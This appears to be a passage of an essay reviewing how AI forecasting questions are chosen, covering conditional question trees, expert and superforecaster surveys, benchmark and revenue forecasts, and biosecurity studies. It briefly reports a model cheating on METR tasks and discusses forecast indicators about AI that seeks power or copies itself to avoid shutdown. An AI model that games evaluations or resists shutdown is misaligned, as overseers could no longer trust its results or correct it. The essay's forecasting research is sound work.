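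The team turned the ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated them, spending about a minute on each, and the team used these and other ratings to choose a short list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each short-listed question, and 11 experts answered random selections from the list. The table gives some of the results as average percentages of the maximum value of information. Its last question comes from Metaculus and the rest come from the interviews.

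| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little to reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
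| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, spending on computing is high, experts find AI hard to align, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

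"Aligned" here means that a system reliably pursues what its developers intend. The superforecasters learned most from visible harm, while the experts learned most from signs that alignment was failing. The experts found questions for later dates about nine times as informative as questions for 2030. This is another example of the conflict between rigor and relevance.

The two groups drew opposite conclusions from one event. If no capable and aligned system existed by 2070, experts would on average consider extinction 1.5 times as likely as before, while superforecasters would consider it 0.8 times as likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI. A question writer who wanted to know about alignment alone would have to add "if AGI exists" to the question.

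For comparison, the researchers had superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold in the same way. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Harm from AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions and 7% on the platforms' questions. AI capabilities and investment accounted for 36% of the labels on the interview questions and 48% on the platforms'.

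One superforecaster had a large effect on these averages. This person gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. That event accounted for half of the forecaster's total extinction risk (0.5% × 10% is 0.05%), so the question scored 25% of the maximum for this forecaster. Without that answer, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the interview questions' advantage would shrink from ninefold to roughly sixfold. The main result would still hold, but the ranking at the top of the table does not mean much, since no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant.

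The comparison also favors the method. People on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had asked them to write questions that would be informative about extinction. We expect experts paid to look for such questions to do better even without a tree. A fairer test would include a second group of experts who are offered the same prize and help with writing questions but don't use a tree.

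The screening stage also needs work, because one-minute judgments are evidently too rough for deciding which questions to discard. Screening removed the question about a million deaths, which scored highest of all when the researchers restored it in a later survey. The researchers had also included a randomly chosen low-rated question, about AI systems buying goods on their own, and the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

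### Putting the questions together

Scores for single questions don't show how the questions interact. Two questions may provide the same information, and two weak signals may be alarming together. Seven of the superforecasters therefore estimated the risk of extinction for all 16 combinations of four high-scoring events: mass deaths from AI, people shut out of ordinary life, power-seeking and feasible pathogens. They would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as before if all four happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did.

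Asking about every combination of answers quickly becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations. The exercise may also change people's minds. The group's average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94% in this one, about eight months later. One member went from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%, either because of events in the meantime or because they had now thought through the scenarios.

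A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered why experts would be more worried after AI had shut people out of ordinary life. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of harm might not provoke much of a response. It added that in its other project, worried participants expected less risk after a series of deadly AI accidents. But that project had two versions of the question, and the worried group's median risk after the accidents was 17% in one and 37% in the other. Small changes in wording or procedure can apparently reverse the direction of an answer, so a policymaker shouldn't infer from these numbers that preventing the event would reduce the risk.

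McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people can make good conditional forecasts over such long periods. Many participants first gave answers that broke the rules of probability, and the survey had to prompt them to revise. The researchers propose asking the same people again after 2030 to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a Metaculus series where anyone can forecast, pairs the extinction question with four of the indicators, one at a time.

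### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried a related method on people who already disagreed. They recruited 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, argued and looked for "cruxes," questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

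The two groups hardly converged. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Some of those who lowered their estimates credited the public attention to AI after GPT-4 rather than their opponents' arguments. The remaining disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because each side could summarize the other's case well.

The table shows how informative the median member of each group found some of the questions, again as a percentage of the maximum. All but the last resolve by 2030.

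| Event | Worried | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Major powers go to war | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction are on the way | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| AI's coding ability reaches a set level | 0.48% | 0.00% |
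| US growth averages more than 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| World growth becomes transformative by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% |

Only the question about AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown scored well with both groups. Skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would change their views. Several more years without such a demonstration would reassure the worried group.

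Near-term economic growth and several popular measures of AI capability were nearly useless as cruxes, but they may still be useful for forecasting other outcomes. A finance ministry, for example, would find growth before 2030 very informative about growth in the 2040s. A ranking of questions by value of information holds only for one ultimate question and one group of people, so forecasters have to choose the distant outcome before they choose the indicators.

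Each group learned a lot from whether people it trusted had changed their minds. That is sensible, since experts presumably change their minds for a reason, but it makes a poor forecasting target because those experts still have to decide what to watch.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the answer to each question would narrow the disagreement. For a typical pair of opponents, the best question would be expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This reduction is small, but for some people the laws of probability rule out a much larger one. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or higher, because the current forecast would then already have to be above 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute says more generally that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would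 probably disagree less already.

The groups also disagreed less about the danger of AI than about its timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. So indicators for 2030 can provide little evidence about a disagreement that mostly concerns the centuries after 2100.

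### Different people, different trees

Although the medians were low, Rosenberg and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they took each person's most informative question. Its median value was 5.3% of the maximum in the worried group and 9.5% among the skeptics. Most people would learn something from at least one question, but that question varied from person to person.

Molly Hickman, who worked on both studies, offers an explanation in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, based on work with Rajashree Agrawal. People who disagree often think in different "primitives," the basic concepts they use to build a view of the world. One person might think governments are either competent in every crisis or incompetent in every crisis, so questions about two crises are almost the same question to them. Another might think the crises have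 little in common and need both answers. A single tree for both people would be redundant for the first or incomplete for the second.

Hickman suggests that each person build a tree and then forecast on the other's. They can then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or whether it belongs in the tree. This would have helped with the question about aligned AI in 2070, where the two groups probably had different worlds in mind.

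Building a tree can also expose inconsistent beliefs. In one of Hickman's examples, someone first puts an outcome at 10%, then estimates the probability and effect of a related event and finds that these estimates imply 13%. Hickman's version of the formula doesn't require forecasters to fix such conflicts, because she counts a change of mind as a sign that the question was informative. This is reasonable for a conversation but risky for choosing forecasting targets. If the person now says 13% whether or not the event happens, the event is irrelevant to their forecast. But with the original 10% in the formula, the question still scores 1.4% of the maximum, more than most of the questions in McCaslin and colleagues' study. Question writers should therefore ask for a revised starting probability before calculating a score.

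Even a good question tree leaves out much of what readers want to know. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* credits the adversarial collaboration with listing its cruxes and measuring how much disagreement they explain, but argues that readers can't use them to update their own views of the world. A table of scores shows that a war between major powers would alarm the worried group, but readers need the group's reasons to decide whether it should alarm them too.

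### Questions written by machines

The biggest practical obstacle to using conditional trees is the labor they require. For one topic, McCaslin and colleagues needed two dozen interviews, a team of question writers and many hours of forecasting, and they found experts much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. They recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each, and they think language models could do some of the writing and sorting.

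Hickman and Agrawal tried this at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the room wrote possible cruxes for a hard question, such as what share of married couples worldwide will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated those cruxes along with others written by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, the raters found the model's cruxes more informative, though Hickman warns that the test was very small.

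The evidence that machines can write ordinary forecasting questions is much better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. The agents researched each one on the web and proposed questions, and other agents added precise resolution criteria. Further agents then graded every question for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it. Keeping only the questions with top grades and removing duplicates left 1,499 of 14,073.

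An expert who checked 100 of the questions had to cancel three, and Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the full set are sound. Metaculus, where people write the questions, cancels about 8%. The cancellation rate for the machine-written questions could plausibly be from 1% to 8%, so it is probably no higher than Metaculus's, but not certainly lower. The agents also resolved about 95% of questions correctly. They had most trouble when they had to search a database or confirm that an obscure event had not happened.

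A question can be well formed and still not be worth asking. When expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the machine-generated questions, they accepted about three-quarters, rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting, and thought 8% were flawed. Many questions were about whether, within three months, a large institution would do what it had announced, and the answer was almost always no. The agents that graded the questions checked that the wording was clear and that the question rewarded good judgment, but none estimated how much the answer would reveal about a more important outcome.

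Bosse and colleagues also tested whether splitting a question into smaller ones improves a forecast. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, GPT-5 researched and forecast each one, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to answer the main question. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data, which is fairly strong evidence of a small improvement.

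It's less clear that splitting the question caused the improvement. Answering the subquestions involved extra research, some of it done two days later, and as much extra research on the main question might have helped equally. The gain also came entirely from calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities matched the frequency of events. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. All the models Bosse and colleagues tested tended to overestimate the chance of "yes," so the subquestions may mainly have corrected that bias, which lowering every forecast could also do. Since every question resolved within about three months, the experiment can't show whether subquestions help with forecasts for 2050.

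Bosse and colleagues consider conditional questions perhaps the most promising next step, but they have not yet tried to generate them. As recently as November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI forecasters did worse than top superforecasters on such questions, so people would probably still have to rate the results. Rating is the most tedious part of the work, and it would fall to the experts who were least willing to do it.

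## How past targets have performed

Some AI forecasts are old enough to check. In the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs next to those of human champions. The programs' ratings had been rising for decades, and extending the trend suggested that a program would soon match the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

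Chess ratings suit this kind of forecast unusually well. A rating depends on results against other rated players, so it has no maximum, unlike a test score. Human champions are rated on the same scale, so the rating a computer needs to match them is obvious. The extrapolation predicted the capability well, but it would have been a poor guide to impact, because Deep Blue's win changed little outside chess.

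### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition math problems that Steinhardt's group had created, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI could recognize actions in videos and classify images altered to fool it.

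Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first forecasts with the results. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on videos and somewhat slower on altered images.

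The 12.7% forecast for MATH was too low only because of timing. Google researchers published the 50.3% result on June 30, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. A score on a fixed date is a fragile target when a single paper can raise it by 43 points. A question about when AI would pass 50% would have been more robust, because publishing the result a day later would have changed the answer by only one day.

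Still, the forecasters should have allowed for such a jump. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter, but that doesn't fully explain why they missed it. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that didn't face this limit. The score that AI reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. As a precedent, a commenter on Steinhardt's post cited LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

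Forecasts were more accurate in the second year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) checks the forecasts he published in July 2022 for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again, with a median forecast of 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two existing methods would probably give 74.2%.

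He had also written down which improvements he expected and how much each would add, so he could check his reasons as well as his numbers. He had identified most of the right causes but forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data. Decomposing a forecast makes this kind of check possible, even where it doesn't improve the forecast.

The contest's rules also determined which results counted. The paper that set the MATH record also had a method that scored about 10% higher, but that method used training data the rules did not allow. Soon after the deadline, another group reached 84.3% by letting GPT-4 run code, which the ban on calculators would also have excluded. Forecasting what AI could do with ordinary tools would have required a question that allowed them.

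### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt's contest covered only capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

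The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
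| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' answers imply that the chance of all four outcomes happening was about 1 in 32,000 if the outcomes were independent, and 2.3% if they were as closely correlated as possible. All four depended on the progress of language models, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake about language models than of four separate mistakes.

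On climate technology, participants made the opposite error and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year were 0.32 million tons among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen plants take years to build and AI software doesn't. That may explain the contrast with the AI forecasts better than a general tendency to underestimate what technology can do and overestimate how quickly anyone will deploy it.

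Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The group median was much more accurate than a typical individual but did not beat trend extrapolation. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A question writer can calculate what both rules predict in advance and prefer questions where the predictions clearly differ, because these leave more room for judgment.

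The institute had hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust by seeing who was accurate in the short term. But the correlations between accuracy and views on the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the accurate forecasters do not share a position that others could adopt. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term forecasting, since nobody knows the long-term outcomes yet.

### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern in 2025

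The best direct comparison between types of target comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 421 people forecast benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, public concern and OpenAI's own risk ratings for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

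Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The table's fifth column roughly measures error on a common scale. For percentages, it is the ratio of the odds, so a forecast of 62% (1.6 to 1) and a result of 82% (4.6 to 1) differ by a factor of 2.8. For the other quantities, it is the ratio between the forecast and the result. The last column shows how many respondents gave an 80% range that contained the result.

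| Target | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Error factor | Ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.0 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7 | 87% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.8 | 70% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 | 86% |
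| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 | 73% |

Epoch AI concludes that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on everything else. The error factors support this less clearly than the raw numbers do. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, which limits how far off a forecast can look, but revenue has no maximum. When error is measured in odds, the forecasters missed Cybench by more than they missed revenue.

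The ranges are better evidence for Epoch AI's conclusion because they reflect how hard each respondent thought the question was. On average, 81% of the ranges contained the benchmark results, which is almost exactly the share that should have, compared with 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern. But only about a third of respondents gave valid ranges. All the answers to a question were also tested against the same outcome, so the comparison depends on five benchmark results and two other outcomes.

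The median forecast for FrontierMath was one of the survey's most accurate, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, and the record on the benchmark jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median of forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median of those made after it was 10% too high. The median of all the forecasts was almost equal to the result.

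The scores were less reliable than they look. The organizers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI later revised the year's top score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The starting value for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's tests and the final one from Epoch AI's, which often give lower scores. Some respondents also guessed too low on Cybench because they were forecasting what companies would report as well as what AI could do, and they thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores for hacking.

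The revenue forecasts were too low for simpler reasons. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. People unusually confident about AI therefore still underestimated a deployment target, the reverse of the tournament's result for hydrogen and carbon capture.

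Public concern was the survey's closest thing to an impact target. A few respondents expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the top problem because of job losses or fears about safety, but the actual share barely moved.

Relying on a company's own categories is risky because the company can drop them. One of four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April. On the other three, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three resolved "yes". The average Brier score of these three forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

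Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* gives the platform's forecasts on the same questions. Metaculus users came closer on revenue ($20.6 billion) and Cybench (73.9%), but their FrontierMath forecast (59.8%) was far too high. They can revise their forecasts during the year, so it isn't fair to compare them with people who answered once in the winter.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at forecasting benchmarks than those who expected them later. This undermines an inference described by the AI Futures Project, which observes that the accuracy of respondents as a whole would "naively indicate" that AI is on track to reach human level in 2030, their median date. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will replace workers, if one of them thinks the tests leave out most of what workers do.

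### Time horizons in 2026

AI progress overtook a forecast even faster in the LEAP survey of spring 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year (3 hours) and nearly matched the experts' (3.4 hours). Naam reads METR's chart as showing about 4 hours for the same model, which would have exceeded every group's median, but the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes is more precise.

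As in the 2022 tournament, a simple trend line would have been a better guide than the experts' median forecast. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median implied that it would double about every 216 days. At the 131-day doubling time that METR had found for 50% horizons, the record would reach 5.8 hours by the end of December.

Even 5.8 hours may be too low. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon, about a work week, is 2.5 times Mythos Preview's. If the 80% horizon grew in proportion, it is now between seven and eight hours, more than twice what the panel expected. The estimate is rough because Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks between the two measurements.

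A question like this also depends on which systems METR measures. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in early September it still had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7. Even when METR tests a system, it may not get a reliable figure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June. Its time horizon was about 11 hours with those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, so a forecaster could have predicted the model's ability perfectly and still been unable to predict the official result.

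AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on January 25, also covers the growth rate. Its questions resolve at the end of December, so they can't be scored yet. Manifold has a market on one of them, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In March, its traders' median was about four months, and they gave only a 5% chance to anything above seven months. A month later, the LEAP experts' median implied a doubling time of about seven months. The two questions differ in their success rates and rules, but the traders' expectations were much closer to the latest estimate, 3.6 months.

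People who study these measurements professionally were surprised too. Ajeya Cotra came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey and later joined METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she writes that the software forecasts she made on January 14, 2026 seemed much too conservative by February.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research may have been too low as well, though the evidence is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI's contribution to building better AI), Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's later findings at Anthropic imply a speedup of about 1.7 times, but the low end of the uncertainty range, about 1.2, is within Greenblatt's forecast. This target may never have a clear result, unlike a test score.

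### A capability's date and the risk that follows

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that covered a capability and an impact together. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory experiments.

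Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey, according to tests by the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. AI had probably also met another of the study's 13 conditions, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. The capability forecasts were at least five years too late.

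The risk forecast remains untested because 2028 hasn't arrived, and a year without such an epidemic would barely test it. The chance of a quiet year is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 quiet years in a row to favor the lower figure by ten to one. An epidemic in 2028 would favor the higher figure by five to one, but a single event could not show whether AI was the reason for the higher risk.

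A later survey suggests that people do not always update as such conditional forecasts imply. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median forecast was still 0.3%, although o3 had already matched the virologists and the definition of a major outbreak now also included those causing $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were not the same people as in the first study, and some may not have known about o3's result or may have expected better safeguards. Experts in the first study thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders could cancel most of the added risk.

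Parry and colleagues focused mainly on a randomized trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came out, the 77 respondents predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

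| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two success rates represent about five and four people who succeeded, so chance could easily explain the difference. But if the true success rate with AI were 27%, a result as low as 5.2% would almost never occur.

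Forecasters thus made opposite errors on two targets related to the same danger. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and they expected it to help novices in a laboratory trial much more than it did. Even with good advice, novices still have to do practical work such as keeping cells alive. The trial is much closer to the feared impact than the test is, and after seeing its results, the respondents who were surveyed again lowered their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. However, newer models may help more. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median respondent would put the risk at 0.7%.

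### Which forecasts have come due

Most of these results concern capabilities because those questions resolve soonest. A benchmark question can resolve in a year, while the forecasts of US growth and employment above are for 2030 and 2050. The few results for deployment and impact are mixed. Forecasters underestimated growth in AI revenue but overestimated growth in public concern and how much AI would help laboratory novices. Three results are too few to establish whether people usually overestimate AI's effects.

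The capability results are more numerous but hardly independent. Together, Steinhardt's two rounds, the 2022 tournament and AI Digest's survey supply 15 test results, including several on MATH and MMLU. If the errors on every pair of results had a correlation of 0.5, all 15 would provide about as much information on forecasters' general bias as two independent results.

Nobody chose the questions at random, either. Researchers build benchmarks around skills that AI lacks but might soon acquire, and companies then train their models to do well on the popular ones. Surprising results also get more attention. Steinhardt's first review covered four benchmarks, including one on altered images, where progress was slow. His second covered only MATH and MMLU, the two he considered most notable, and results on both had exceeded the original forecasts by a wide margin. To build a better record, organizers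 would need to draw questions at random from a broad list and report every result, including the unsurprising ones.

More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. Some are about economic measures, such as labor force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.
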